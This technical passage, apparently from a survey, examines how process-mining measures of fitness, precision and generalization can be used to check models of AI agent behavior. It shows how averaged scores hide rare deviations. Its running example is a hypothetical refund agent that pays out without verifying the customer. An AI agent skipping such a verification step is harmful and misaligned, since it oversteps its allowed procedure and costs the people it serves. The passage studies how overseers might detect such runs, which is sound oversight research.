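Cho and colleagues' replay probably skips a failed step and continues. When they replaced one activity in ten with a random one in the SWE-agent runs, which average 87 steps, fitness fell only to 0.818. A replay that stopped at the first failure would rarely get that far. The difference matters when comparing results, because the run s, r, v, e scores 0.25 on the concurrent net if the replay stops at r and 0.75 if it skips r and continues.

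Here are the three measures for five faulty runs, all computed against the concurrent net with the added start place. Prefix replay stops at the first failure.

| Run | What the agent did | Token replay | Alignment | Prefix replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, r, e | Refunded without verification | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| v, s, r | Refunded but never replied | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| s, r, v, e | Verified after the refund | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
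| v, s, s, r, e | Searched twice | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| r, v, s, r, e, e | Refunded too early and again later, replied twice | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

None of the columns ranks the runs by how much they should worry the shop. A redundant search is harmless, yet its alignment score is only slightly better than that of an unverified refund. The penalty also shrinks as runs get longer, so one missing step in a run of 100 lowers the alignment score by less than 0.01. The measures show how much of a run the model explains, and an overseer still has to examine the rest.

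### Time and computing power

Prefix replay takes one look-up per step, and Cho and colleagues report times of 0.003 to 0.015 milliseconds per run. Token replay takes longer because of the silent transitions, and alignments take the longest. On a log of 43,809 cases from a 2018 process mining competition, Berti and van der Aalst's token replay took about two and a half minutes, while a standard alignment tool took two hours and twenty minutes. Both finished in under a second on their smallest logs.

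Concurrency makes alignments slow to compute. If many activities can happen in any order, the net has a huge number of states, and the search may have to visit a large share of them. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* shows that the general problem is PSPACE-complete for safe nets, in which no place ever holds more than one token. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no efficient general solution. If the number of tokens in the whole net has a fixed limit, the time grows only polynomially.

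An automaton behaves like a Petri net with a single token, so its alignments are easy to compute. The SWE-agent automaton has 25 states, and a run of 87 steps has 88 positions, so the search graph has 2,200 nodes. An ordinary computer can search that almost instantly. Speed is therefore a weak reason to choose prefix replay over alignments for an automaton of this size.

Processing identical traces only once helps with large concurrent nets. It saves a lot of work in an office where thousands of cases follow the same route. It would save less with a coding agent, since the 2,000 SWE-agent runs follow 1,730 different paths.

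Token replay and prefix replay need only the current state and the next step, so an operator can run them while the agent is still working. In *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption*, Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2026) also use this property to check encrypted logs. The log's owner sends one encrypted step at a time, and the model's owner updates the tokens and counters without decrypting anything. A company could in principle check its agent against an outside party's model without revealing what its customers asked for. So far the researchers have tried the method on a synthetic log.

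### Models that score too well

The flower model allows any sequence of its activities, so its fitness is 1 under all three measures for every log that contains only those activities, including a log of random sequences.

Real algorithms do produce models that accept any run. Cho and colleagues tried evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), a method for learning automata that normally needs examples of forbidden sequences, which agent logs lack. Without those examples to rule out any merge, EDSM merged everything into a single state and scored a fitness of 1.000 on all ten datasets for which they list its results. If ranked by fitness alone, it would tie with or beat every other method they tested.

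In Cho and colleagues' automata, every state is an acceptable place to stop, so a run that breaks off early counts as complete. When they cut runs short, fitness stayed the same on all four datasets they tried, while replacing activities lowered it to between 0.66 and 0.88. Missing these early stops is a problem for agents, because they often crash, give up or run out of budget. For example, the run v, s, r, in which the customer gets the money but no answer, has perfect prefix fitness. Token replay and alignments both penalize it, since they require the model to reach its final state.

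To make prefix replay detect incomplete runs, the analyst can simply add an artificial "end" activity to every trace before extracting the automaton. In the refund example, "end" only ever follows e, so v, s, r, end fails at its last step and scores 0.75. This stops working if the log already contains interrupted runs, because the automaton then allows runs to end where those were interrupted. The analyst would have to label interruptions separately from proper endings.

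Partial credit lets a model omit an entire kind of behavior and lose very little fitness. Suppose a model allows only vsre and svre, so every conversation ends in a refund. Two of the ten recorded runs contradict it. Both are vse runs, and each needs one inserted refund, which lowers its fitness by 1/7. The average fitness over the log is still 0.97. An overseer who saw only this average would not know that the model leaves out every case in which the agent did not pay.

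### One bad run in a thousand

Averages hide rare deviations even better. Suppose the log has 1,000 runs, of which 999 fit the concurrent net and one is s, r, e. The average alignment fitness is

(999 × 1 + 0.83) / 1,000 = 0.9998.

Token replay gives a fitness of 0.9999, which most reports would round to 1.00. It pools its counters over the whole log before applying the formula, instead of averaging the scores of the runs, so longer runs have more weight. The average score of the runs is 0.9993 even with the milestone cost of 10 for a missing verification.

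A fitness of 0.9998 is a fair summary for an insurer that wants to know whether a diagram describes its work, but the one run in a thousand may be the only one that matters to someone responsible for an agent that pays out money. In Cho and colleagues' tests on new runs, fitness was no better than guessing at separating failures from successes.

It is better to keep the individual alignments and use the average only as a summary. Grouping the runs by deviation would give entries such as "verification missing before refund: 1 run", which an overseer can look up. The lowest score in the log is also worth reporting, though a long run with a serious fault may not have the lowest score.

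A search for poorly fitting runs can find the dangerous run only if the model excludes it. The directly-follows automaton allows s, r, e, so the run has a fitness of 1 under all three measures and the search would miss it.

### Perfect scores at checkers

*M2-PALE* shows what can happen when an evaluation measures only fitness. The researchers had two programs play checkers against each other with three pieces a side. Both programs chose their moves by combining random simulations of the rest of the game with a short exhaustive search. The researchers recorded 100 games for each setting and made a separate log for each player. Each activity combined the opponent's last move, the player's own move and the points it earned, with directions such as "left, up" in place of exact squares.

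Three algorithms produced the models, which were then checked in ProM, a standard process mining toolkit. ProM could not check the models from iDHM, which left 18 Petri nets from the Alpha miner and 18 from the Inductive Miner. ProM reports the fitness of whole runs, the share of recorded steps that have a counterpart in the model (move-log fitness), and the share of the model's steps that have a counterpart in the recording (move-model fitness).

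Splitting the score this way showed that one Alpha net was far too small, which a single low score would not have revealed. The net had a move-model fitness of 0.91 but a move-log fitness of only 0.15. Most of what it required occurred in the games, but it could not match about 73 of the 85 moves in an average run.

The researchers counted a net as fitting only if all three of its scores equaled 1. All 18 Inductive Miner nets met this standard, but only nine of the 18 Alpha nets did. The other nine Alpha nets had a trace fitness between 0.09 and 0.21. The researchers concluded that the Inductive Miner gives better insight into how the programs decide.

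That conclusion doesn't follow, because the basic version of the Inductive Miner guarantees perfect fitness on any log. Where it finds no structure, it falls back on a flower model of the activities concerned. Its perfect score may therefore be no evidence of how the players behave.

The scores themselves are also doubtful. The tables give a number of states for each net, apparently the average number visited in the search for an alignment. It is between 200,004 and 200,020 for all 18 Inductive Miner nets, so the search probably hit a limit of 200,000 and stopped before finishing. It is exactly 1 for the nine Alpha nets with perfect scores, but the runs average more than 60 moves, and a search that visits one state can hardly have replayed them. The appendix also describes one Alpha net for the white player as fitting, while the tables give it a trace fitness of 0.14.

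The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure precision, generalization or simplicity, and attribute this to technical limits in ProM. But they still gave the nets to GPT-5 and asked it to explain why a player chose one move, rejected another and might plan a third. Such explanations rely on the order of moves in the net, so they are useful only if the net rules out orders that the players would avoid. Nobody checked whether it does, and a fitness of 1 doesn't show it, because a flower model of the same games, which allows moves in any order, would also have had a fitness of 1.

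## Precision: does the model allow runs that were never recorded?

Precision measures how well a model excludes behavior that was not recorded, so the flower model should score poorly on it despite scoring well on fitness. Precision is harder to compute because a fitness measure only has to check the finitely many runs in the log, while a precision measure has to account for the runs the model allows, and a model with a loop allows infinitely many.

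The obvious measure divides the number of distinct recorded runs that the model allows by the total number of runs it allows. *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining* (Tax, Lu and colleagues, 2017) traces this ratio to a 2006 proposal by Greco and colleagues. It works for two of the refund agent's models. The trace model scores 3/3, and the concurrent net scores 3/4 because it also allows sve, which was never recorded. But the directly-follows automaton lets v and s alternate any number of times, so it allows infinitely many runs and scores zero, as does the flower model. Syring and colleagues point out that the ratio is strictly undefined in such cases. Agents retry failed calls and repeat searches, so most models of agents contain a loop and would get the same useless score.

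A second difficulty is that the log is only a sample, so *Discovering Process Models With Long-Term Dependencies While Providing Guarantees* (2022) describes the common precision measures as approximations. They differ in which part of the model's extra behavior they count.

### Escaping edges

The most widely used precision measure, according to *Mining Non-Redundant Local Process Models From Sequence Databases* (2017), is based on escaping edges. Muñoz-Gama and Carmona proposed it in 2010. It avoids infinite sets by examining the model only at points that recorded runs have reached.

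A prefix is the beginning of a run, such as v, s. For each recorded prefix, one lists the steps that recorded runs took next and the steps that the model allows next. A step that the model allows there but no recorded run took is an escaping edge. Each prefix p gets a weight w(p), the number of runs that reached it and went on, and the precision is

Σ w(p) × (steps taken after p) / Σ w(p) × (steps allowed after p).

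The refund log has seven prefixes that are followed by another step. The last four columns show how many next steps each model allows after each one.

| Prefix | Weight | Steps taken next | Flower model | Automaton | Concurrent net | Trace model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 10 | v, s | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| v | 7 | s | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| v, s | 7 | r, e | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| v, s, r | 5 | e | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
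| s | 3 | v | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| s, v | 3 | r | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| s, v, r | 3 | e | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 55 | 152 | 78 | 58 | 55 |
| **Precision** | | | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The automaton loses precision in the second row. All seven runs that began with v continued with s. The automaton also allows r at that point, because the refund came directly after the verification in the svre runs.

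The automaton has five escaping edges in total:

- r after v (weight 7)
- v after v, s (weight 7)
- r after s (weight 3)
- e after s (weight 3)
- s after s, v (weight 3)

The weights of the five escaping edges add up to 23, the difference between 78 and 55. The third edge leads to s, r, e, the refund without verification. Removing this edge from the model would raise the precision only from 0.71 to 0.73, whereas removing the pointless second verification after v, s would raise it to 0.77. The weights reflect how often the agent reached a point, not how much damage the next step could do. The list of escaping edges is more useful to an overseer than the score, because it takes a minute to read and includes the alarming unverified refund.

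Tax and colleagues describe two versions of the calculation, one weighting each prefix by the number of visits and the other by the number of events that followed. The weights differ only for prefixes where a run ends. The flower model still allows four steps after e, and counting those at the end of all ten runs would lower its precision from 0.36 to 0.29.

When the model does not allow a recorded run, the usual solution is to use alignment to replace it with the closest run that the model does allow. If the refund log had an eleventh run, sre, two runs of the concurrent net would be equally close, vsre and svre. The first gives a precision of 0.95 and the second 0.94. Averaging over all the best alignments removes this arbitrary choice but can take very long. In a test by Tax and colleagues, the calculation had not finished after eight hours for a flower model with three activities and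 a log of one trace. Replacing the run also means that the calculation treats an unverified refund as a verified one.

Precision also depends on the activity names. If an analyst merges v and s into a single activity, the automaton's precision falls from 0.71 to 0.62, because the first and second look-ups are no longer distinct in the automaton. But if the analyst names every step "step", precision is perfect, as fitness is, because the only step the automaton allows is always one the agent took.

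### What lies beyond the first wrong step

An escaping edge counts the same whatever the model allows after it. Suppose somebody changes the trace model so that the agent can repeat a refund. If the model allows one repetition, r becomes an escaping edge after v, s, r and after s, v, r, and the precision is 55/63, or 0.87. If the model allows any number of repetitions, the precision is still 0.87, because no recorded run goes past the first refund. Both versions score far better than the automaton, although one of them allows unlimited refunds.

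Chatain, Boltenhagen and Carmona (2019), in *Anti-Alignments*, use a similar example from banking, in which a loop around the payment step allows five payments for a single transfer. They point out that most precision measures hardly react to the loop. Their remedy is the anti-alignment. An alignment finds the run of the model that is closest to a recorded trace, while an anti-alignment finds the run that is furthest from all of them. Precision is then

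1 − (distance from that run to the nearest recorded trace).

The distance between two runs is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other, divided by their combined length. In the concurrent net, the furthest run is sve. One insertion turns it into svre, so the distance is 1/7 and the precision is 0.86. The trace model contains only recorded runs and scores 1.

The automaton's loop lets it alternate between v and s indefinitely. The longer it does so, the closer the distance gets to 1, so the precision falls to 0, the same as the flower model's. Chatain and colleagues therefore divide the distance by (1 + ε) raised to the length of the run, where ε is a small number that the analyst chooses, and look for the run with the largest result. With ε = 0.05, the automaton scores 0.67 and the concurrent net 0.88. The two refund models now get different scores, 0.91 with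 one repetition and 0.72 with unlimited repetitions.

However, the score of a model with loops depends heavily on ε. With ε = 0.02, the automaton's precision drops from 0.67 to 0.50, while that of the loop-free net barely changes. Chatain and colleagues admit that somebody has to choose ε in advance and suggest using the same value across comparisons. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* describes an earlier version of the measure that required the analyst to set a maximum run length instead.

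Searching for the furthest run also takes a lot of computation. Even when the run's length is limited, deciding whether a run at a given distance exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Chatain and colleagues translate the question into a large logical formula and pass it to a general-purpose solver.

Unlike a ratio of sums, an anti-alignment gives an overseer a concrete run to inspect. But the most unusual run need not be the most dangerous. With ε = 0.05, the run that determines the automaton's score consists of five rounds of verifying and searching, followed by a reply. The unverified refund is only one insertion away from a recorded trace, so an analyst who inspects only the anti-alignment would miss it.

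### Comparing rates of growth

Another way to deal with infinitely many runs is to measure how quickly the number of runs grows with run length. *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications* (Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues, 2018) bases its measure on this growth rate, whose logarithm is called topological entropy.

Growth alone would not separate the automaton from a finite list. The automaton has exactly three complete runs of every length from three steps up, so their number does not grow at all. Polyvyanyy and colleagues solve this by joining runs end to end, with a special marker between them, and counting the resulting strings. Every run that a model allows then adds to the number of possible combinations. Precision is

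(growth factor of the recorded runs that the model allows) / (growth factor of all runs that the model allows).

For the refund log, the growth factor x comes from a short equation. There are two distinct traces of four steps and one of three, and the marker adds one step to each, so

2/x⁵ + 1/x⁴ = 1,

which gives x ≈ 1.27. With each additional step, there are about 27% more strings. For a model with loops, the factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that counts the steps between the automaton's states, including the marker that leads back to the start. It is 1.36 for the concurrent net, 1.73 for the automaton and 5 for the flower model, where any of four activities or the marker can come next. The precision scores are therefore 0.93 for the net, 0.73 for the automaton and 0.25 for the flower model.

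The main advantage of this measure is that allowing even one more unrecorded run always lowers the score, whether or not the model has loops. Anti-alignments do not guarantee this, because an additional run changes nothing if another run is further away. (Tax and colleagues had set out five basic requirements for precision measures, and none of those they examined met all five.)

The scores are hard to interpret, though. The flower model scores 0.25 because there are four activities. With 24 activities and the same three traces, it would score 0.05, so scores from logs with different numbers of activities are not comparable. The measure also ignores how often each trace occurred, and a recorded run that differs from the model in a single step adds nothing to the score.

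In *Entropia*, Polyvyanyy and colleagues offer a variant that allows a set number of skipped steps. In one example, allowing two skips in the model's runs and one in the log's raises the precision from 0.776 to 0.833. They report that exact matching usually takes seconds on real logs, but they recommend allowing unlimited skips only for small inputs. All versions require a model with finitely many states.

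None of the three measures can distinguish a harmless addition from a dangerous one. The concurrent net allows the recorded traces plus sve, in which the agent looks things up and pays nothing. A model that allowed the recorded traces plus sre, the unverified refund, would have the same scores: 0.95 with escaping edges, 0.86 with anti-alignments and no length penalty, and 0.93 with growth rates. The scores would match because each added run has three steps, is one insertion away from svre, and diverges from the recorded runs at a point that three of those runs reached.

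### Short stretches and small groups of activities

Measures of another kind break the behavior into small pieces and compare those. One approach, which Syring and colleagues trace to Goedertier and colleagues, invents negative events, meaning steps that presumably could not have happened at a given point. For each event in the log, software takes the few events just before it and searches the whole log for the same short sequence. Any activity that never followed that sequence becomes a negative event. Precision is

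TP / (TP + FP),

where TP counts the steps that the model allows and the log does not rule out, and FP counts the negative events that the model allows.

The result depends on how many preceding events the software uses. With only one, the refund automaton scores 1.00, because it allows exactly those steps that followed the previous activity somewhere in the log. A longer stretch would show that r never followed an s at the very start of a run. But in a real conversation, the verification might come 30 steps before the refund, and sequences of 30 steps hardly ever recur, so the software would have nothing to compare. A later version by vanden Broucke and colleagues combines stretches of different lengths and gives longer matches more weight, but Tax and colleagues show that it also has trouble with rules that link distant steps.

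Leemans and colleagues avoid the problem of distance with a measure called projected precision. For every group of k activities, it deletes all other activities from the log and the model and turns what remains of each into an automaton. For each state of the model's automaton, it then calculates the share of outgoing steps that the log's automaton also has. Finally, it averages these shares over the states and over the groups.

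This works well for the unverified refund. With only v and r left, the refund log contains two traces, vr and v. The automaton also allows r alone, and would still do so if there were 30 other steps in between. An overseer who cares about verification can examine this one pair and ignore the average.

Small groups can miss rules that involve more activities. For every pair of activities, the concurrent net allows exactly what the log contains, so its projected precision with k = 2 is 1.00. The extra run, sve, shows up only in groups that contain v, s and r, because it is new only in combining searching first with not paying. Larger groups require more calculations, since a log with 24 activities has 276 pairs but 2,024 groups of three. Each calculation is small, though, and according to Tax and colleagues the method can handle logs with billions of events. They also found a case in which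 making a model stricter lowered its projected precision.

### Random and shuffled runs

Researchers who extract automata from agent logs have used a test that takes much less work. They generate runs that the agent presumably could not have produced and measure the share that the model rejects. Cho and colleagues call this share precision. They tested their automata on random runs, in which every step is a random activity, and on shuffled runs, which contain the steps of a real run in random order. The automata rejected all of the random runs and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones.

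The test can expose a bad model. A flower model would accept everything, and an automaton from RPNI, another learning algorithm, accepted 75% of the shuffled runs from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. But the results are on a different scale from the other precision scores. Four activities can form 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four steps. If a run may stop in any state, as in the automata of Cho and colleagues, the refund automaton accepts seven of them:

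vsre, svre, svse, vsvs, svsv, vsvr, svsr.

It rejects the other 249, or 97%, but its escaping-edges precision is 0.71. If runs had to end with e, it would accept only the first three and reject 99%.

The two scores differ because they have different denominators. The automaton rejects nearly all of the sequences that the agent never produced, but almost any model with some structure would do that. Only two of the seven sequences it accepts (29%) are in the log. Syring and colleagues describe an analogous pair of measures in process mining, behavioral specificity (the share of negative events that the model forbids) and TP / (TP + FP). When impossible steps far outnumber possible ones, specificity can be close to 1 even if precision is poor.

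| Model | Escaping edges | Anti-alignment, ε = 0.05 | Growth rates | Random four-step runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower model | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Directly-follows automaton | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 97% |
| Concurrent net | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 99% |
| Trace model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% |

Longer runs make the random test even easier to pass. A model that allows half of all activities after every step would accept only 1 in 2²⁰ random runs of 20 steps, or about one in a million. With 24 activities, it would still allow 12 at every point. If the agent only ever takes three of these, the model's escaping-edges precision is 0.25. A 100% rejection rate on coding runs that average 87 steps is therefore weak evidence that a model is precise.

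Shuffled runs are harder to reject because they contain the right activities in the right numbers, but they would not reveal the flaw in the refund automaton. The automaton accepts the three recorded traces and rejects every other reordering of them, so it passes the test perfectly. Its flaw is that it also accepts an unverified refund, which is a run with a step missing, and shuffling never removes a step.

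Cho and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they made small changes to real runs. Their automata rejected at least 90% of the runs with an inserted activity or two swapped neighbors. When one activity was replaced with another, the automata rejected 77% to 100% of the runs, depending on the dataset. Deletions were the hardest to detect. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the automaton rejected 61% of the runs with a deleted step and accepted the rest.

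The refund automaton does far worse. It accepts nine of the 11 sequences that can be made by deleting one step from one of its three recorded traces, including s, r, e. Cho and colleagues suggest that shorter runs are more likely to remain valid beginnings of a run, which is true when the deleted step is the last one. Another reason is that this kind of automaton checks only neighboring steps. If a and c have ever been neighbors, it can't detect that b was deleted from a, b, c. The deletion test matters most to an overseer worried about skipped safety checks, and it would be more useful if it deleted those checks instead of random steps.

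Nobody knows whether all of these artificial runs are impossible. For example, deleting the refund from vsre gives vse, which is a recorded trace. A test that treats every altered run as invalid would penalize a model for accepting vse, so the test should exclude generated runs that are also in the log.

### When the agent really is varied

A loan office with a fixed procedure may go through nearly all of its possible runs in a year. An agent chooses its steps anew on each run, and its tasks vary, so one can object that a faithful model of an agent should have low precision.

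A calculation supports this objection. Suppose an agent's task takes 20 steps, and at each step it chooses freely among four look-ups. The correct model allows all four at every step. There are about a trillion possible runs, so in a log of 1,000, most runs share only their first five or so steps with any other run. After that, each prefix belongs to a single run, so it has only one recorded next step, while the model allows four. The correct model's escaping-edges precision would be about 0.43, and a log with ten times as many runs would raise it only to about 0.50. The trace model would score 1.00 on either log, although it could reproduce almost no new runs.

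Something similar probably happens with SWE-agent, whose 2,000 runs follow 1,730 different paths. When most prefixes are unique, escaping-edges precision is roughly one divided by the average number of next steps the model allows at each point. A low score then shows that the model allows several next steps at most points in a run, but not whether the agent could really have taken them.

Precision is still useful despite this objection. A precision of 0.43 could also come from a loose model of an agent that follows a strict procedure, and that model would be wrong. Interpreting precision therefore requires looking at generalization too. If new runs keep taking the steps that were escaping edges in the old log, the model should allow them. If thousands of new runs never take them, the model is probably too loose, although those runs could still miss a step that happens once in ten thousand.

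People who know the system can sometimes settle the matter sooner. Chatain and colleagues assume that the log used to compute anti-alignments is nearly complete, but they also suggest a way to use anti-alignments to fill gaps in the log. An analyst can show the unrecorded run to someone who knows the process and add it to the log if that person confirms it is valid. For the refund agent, the engineer who built the refund tool could say whether s, r, e is possible, which is the relevant question here even if the shop forbids the run.

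Precision can improve when an agent misbehaves. If the refund agent's eleventh run is s, r, e, the refund after s is no longer an escaping edge, and the automaton's precision rises from 0.71 to 0.75. The automaton is unchanged, but it now describes the agent better because the agent has done something the automaton already allowed.

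## Generalization: will the model hold for runs not yet seen?

A low precision score doesn't show whether the agent could ever take the extra steps that a model allows. That depends on runs outside the log, which are what generalization is about. Syring and colleagues define generalization as the probability that the next run will fit the model. The next run may repeat a recorded trace, so if 95% of new runs do, even the trace model, which allows only the recorded traces, scores 0.95. Reißner and colleagues count only behavior that is missing from the log, so the trace model scores 0.

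Generalization matters in the refund example because the two models disagree about two runs missing from the log. The concurrent net accepts s, v, e, which is harmless, and rejects s, r, e, which is an unverified refund. The directly-follows automaton rejects the harmless run and accepts the unverified refund.

Suppose the refund tool does not check for verification, and that 3% of future runs are s, v, e, 1% are s, r, e, and the rest repeat recorded traces. The net then misses only s, r, e and fits 99% of future runs, while the automaton misses only s, v, e and fits 97%. The net generalizes better, even though the run it misses is the one that could cost the shop money. If the tool rejects unverified refunds, s, r, e never happens and the net fits every run. The ten recorded runs are compatible with either kind of tool. Even if the tool does not check, a log of ten runs has about a two-thirds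 chance of containing neither s, v, e nor s, r, e.

### Learning from examples alone

A longer log would help, but in 1967 E. Mark Gold established a limit on what anyone can learn from a log. In his setting, a learner sees the runs of an unknown system one at a time, and every possible run eventually appears. After each run, the learner guesses the full set of runs that the system can produce. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess again, even if it doesn't know that it has succeeded. Gold's theorem implies that no learner can succeed for every system that an automaton can describe if it sees only runs that the system can produce.

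An agent that searches one or more times and then replies illustrates the proof. It may be limited to any number of searches, or it may have no limit. If a learner succeeds for every agent with a limit and is given only runs with one search, it must eventually guess that the limit is one, because that could be the truth. If runs with two searches are then added, it must eventually guess two, and so on. The agent without a limit could produce all these runs, and every run it could produce eventually appears, but the learner never settles on an answer. A learner that guesses "no limit" from the start is wrong if the real limit is three, and no run will ever contradict its guess.

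Learning is still possible under less demanding conditions than the proof's, which require one learner to handle every possible automaton while seeing the runs in an order chosen to mislead it. An analyst who assumes that the agent's options depend only on its latest activity has far fewer automata to consider. Four activities allow only finitely many, and the analyst has the right one once every pair of neighboring activities that can occur has appeared. Cho and colleagues rely on agents having few activities in this way. They acknowledge that they recover the directly-follows automaton of the observed traces, not the process that generated them.

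Examples of impossible runs would also help, since with enough of them a learner can identify any automaton in Gold's sense. Logs don't contain such examples, but the people who run an agent can often create them. In a test environment, an engineer can call the refund tool without a verification code and see whether the tool rejects the call. A rejection is better evidence that s, r, e is impossible than another thousand ordinary runs.

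### Testing on held-out runs

The most common test, k-fold cross-validation, comes from machine learning. *Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs* (2017), a benchmark of discovery algorithms, uses it to measure generalization. The analyst divides the log into k parts, builds a model from all but one and measures its fitness on the part left out. The analyst repeats this for each part and averages the results.

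With ten parts, the analyst leaves out each run of the refund agent once. The directly-follows automaton scores 1.00, but so does the trace model, which cannot generalize. Every trace in the log occurs at least twice, so a copy of the omitted run always remains. *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction* (2023) raises the same problem for programs that predict the next step of a process. According to the paper, splitting a log at random does not produce a test set of unseen cases, and nobody had explicitly tested such programs on logs that shared little or nothing with their training data.

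How well a random split tests generalization depends on the agent. In the WebArena runs of Cho and colleagues, only 3.8% of runs follow a path that no other run takes, so a random split mostly tests the automaton on paths it was built from. In the SWE-agent runs, the share is 82%. Most held-out SWE-agent runs are therefore new as whole sequences, but the automaton replays them because it only requires that each pair of consecutive activities occurred in the training runs. This is a real success because the automaton allows only about a tenth of the 576 ordered pairs that 24 activities can form.

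A flower model accepts every run that uses known activities, so it would have scored perfectly on the same test however the analyst split the log. By the definition of Syring and colleagues, it also generalizes perfectly. Held-out fitness therefore needs a precision score beside it, preferably one that includes the held-out runs, so that the model isn't penalized for allowing steps that appear in those runs.

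Syring and colleagues object to cross-validation for a different reason. Each round builds a new model from part of the log, so the result rates the algorithm and not the model an overseer will use. Testing the finished model on fresh runs avoids this problem. Fresh runs are much easier to get from agents than from offices, because an operator can run an agent a thousand more times in a test environment, while an insurer has to wait for claims. However, the simulated customers in a test environment may be better behaved than real ones.

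### Leaving out whole variants

A stricter test removes every copy of a distinct trace, which process miners call a variant. *Can deep neural networks learn process model structure?* (2022) proposes doing this for one variant, training a neural network on the remaining runs and having it generate a new log. The new log should contain every variant in the original log, including the one left out, and no others. *Can recurrent neural networks learn process model structure?* (2022) applies the test to 11 artificial processes, leaving out each variant in turn.

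Treating any other new variant as an error makes sense for an artificial process, whose possible runs the researchers can list. With an agent's log, the new variant might be a valid run that nobody has recorded yet. An analyst can still use the rest of the test. Here are the results for the refund agent's automaton, rebuilt each time without one variant:

| Variant left out | Steps missing from the rebuilt automaton | Steps replayed before it gets stuck |
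|---|---|---|
| vsre | s→r | 2 of 4 |
| svre | start→s, s→v, v→r | 0 of 4 |
| vse | s→e | 2 of 3 |

The automaton and the trace model fail all three times, while the flower model passes every time. The test is too harsh for a log with three variants, because each variant is the only evidence for some part of the agent's behavior. Without svre, for example, verification comes first in every remaining run, so no algorithm would have a reason to build a net in which v and s can happen in either order. The test is more informative with hundreds of variants, where most steps occur in several of them.

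For agents, it may be better to hold out whole tasks for testing. In τ²-bench, four language models worked on the same tasks, so a random split can put one model's attempt at a task in the training set and another's in the test set. An overseer who wants to know how the agent will handle new requests should keep all attempts at a task in the same set.

### Counting visits

Other measures need no held-out runs. They estimate from the log how likely the agent is to do something new. In a measure that van der Aalst and two colleagues proposed in 2012, the analyst counts how often the recorded runs took a step from each state of the model (n) and how many different activities followed (w). If the agent has left a state a thousand times and only ever did two things next, a third is unlikely. The estimated probability of a new activity on the next visit is

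w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1)),

or 1 if n is less than w + 2. Generalization is 1 minus the average of this estimate over all events in the log.

The refund agent left state s of the automaton ten times and did three different things next (v, r and e). The estimate for s is therefore 12/90, or 13%. Over all 38 events, the automaton's generalization is 0.92. The trace model, which has a separate state for each recorded prefix, scores 0.86, and the flower model scores 0.99.

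These scores rise when traces repeat. If the log had 100 runs with the same three traces in the same proportions, the trace model's score would rise to 0.999. That would be reasonable if the runs came from 100 unrelated customers, because a fourth trace would then be rare. But running the agent ten times on each of ten requests could produce the same log, which would give little information about an eleventh request.

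A cruder version is based only on how often the runs used each part of the model. *Multi-objective Binary Differential Approach with Parameter Tuning for Discovering Business Process Models* (2024) takes 1 minus the average of 1/√n, where n is an activity's number of executions. *Revisiting the Alpha Algorithm To Enable Real-Life Process Discovery Applications* (2023) uses a similar measure from the software library PM4Py, based on how often a replay revisits the elements of a Petri net. If the elements are transitions, a flower model of the refund agent scores 0.67, because its four transitions were used 10, 10, 8 and 10 times. The concurrent net scores only 0.60 because the silent transition that skips the refund, which the net needs to include conversations that end without a payment, fired just twice.

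Both versions measure how much evidence there is for each part of the model, which is useful, but neither addresses what an unseen run might look like. Parts with plenty of evidence can still combine into a run that never happens. For example, the refund agent has taken every step in the path s, r, e several times.

### Breeding new runs from old ones

According to Syring and colleagues, a comparison of existing generalization measures found that their scores differ greatly. In *Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data*, Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos (2021) try to estimate the system's behavior and then compare the model with that estimate. They adapt the bootstrap, a statistical method for use when only one sample is available. The statistician treats the sample as the whole population, draws many new samples from it and calculates the quantity of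 interest for each.

Drawing runs from the log at random would only return recorded traces, which is no use for judging unseen ones. Polyvyanyy and colleagues therefore let traces breed:

1. Pick two traces at random and look for a stretch of k activities that occurs in both.
2. Cut both traces after this stretch and swap their endings, which gives two offspring.
3. Repeat this until there is a new generation of about the same size as the log, then breed the log with that generation, and so on for thousands of generations.
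4. Pool all generations, draw a large sample of runs and compare the model with it.
5. Draw and compare many such samples, and average the scores.

The comparison uses growth rates and gives two scores. Recall is the share of the estimated system's behavior that the model covers, and precision is the share of the model's behavior that the estimated system can produce. (The paper's formulas swap the two names, but its worked example follows this usual sense.)

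With k = 1, the traces svre and vsre can breed at s because both contain it. Cutting after s splits them into s + vre and vs + re, and swapping the endings produces sre and vsvre. A single breeding step therefore adds the unverified refund, sre, to the estimated system. The harmless sve can never appear, because no recorded trace contains v followed directly by e.

The researchers prove that this works under two assumptions. The system must be a directly-follows automaton, so that the agent's options depend only on its latest activity, and the log must contain every pair of neighboring activities the system can produce. Breeding with k = 1 then creates only valid runs and can create all of them. As the bred samples grow, the estimated scores approach the true ones, so the estimator is statistically consistent. The log itself stays the same, so larger samples do not add pairs that are missing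 from it.

For the refund agent, these assumptions make the system identical to the directly-follows automaton. That automaton therefore gets perfect scores in the limit, while the concurrent net loses points because it excludes s, r, e. But if the refund tool records whether the agent has verified the customer, the agent's options depend on more than its latest activity, and breeding creates runs that cannot happen.

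The same concern applies to agents in general, because a language model can usually use the whole conversation so far. Cho and colleagues measured how uncertain the next activity is in the SWE-agent runs. Without any context, the uncertainty was 2.16 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing the previous activity reduced it to 1.06 bits, and also knowing the one before that reduced it to 0.80. Most of the reduction therefore came from the latest activity, but the earlier one also helped. This average could still hide a rare but important dependence, such as a refund that requires an earlier verification.

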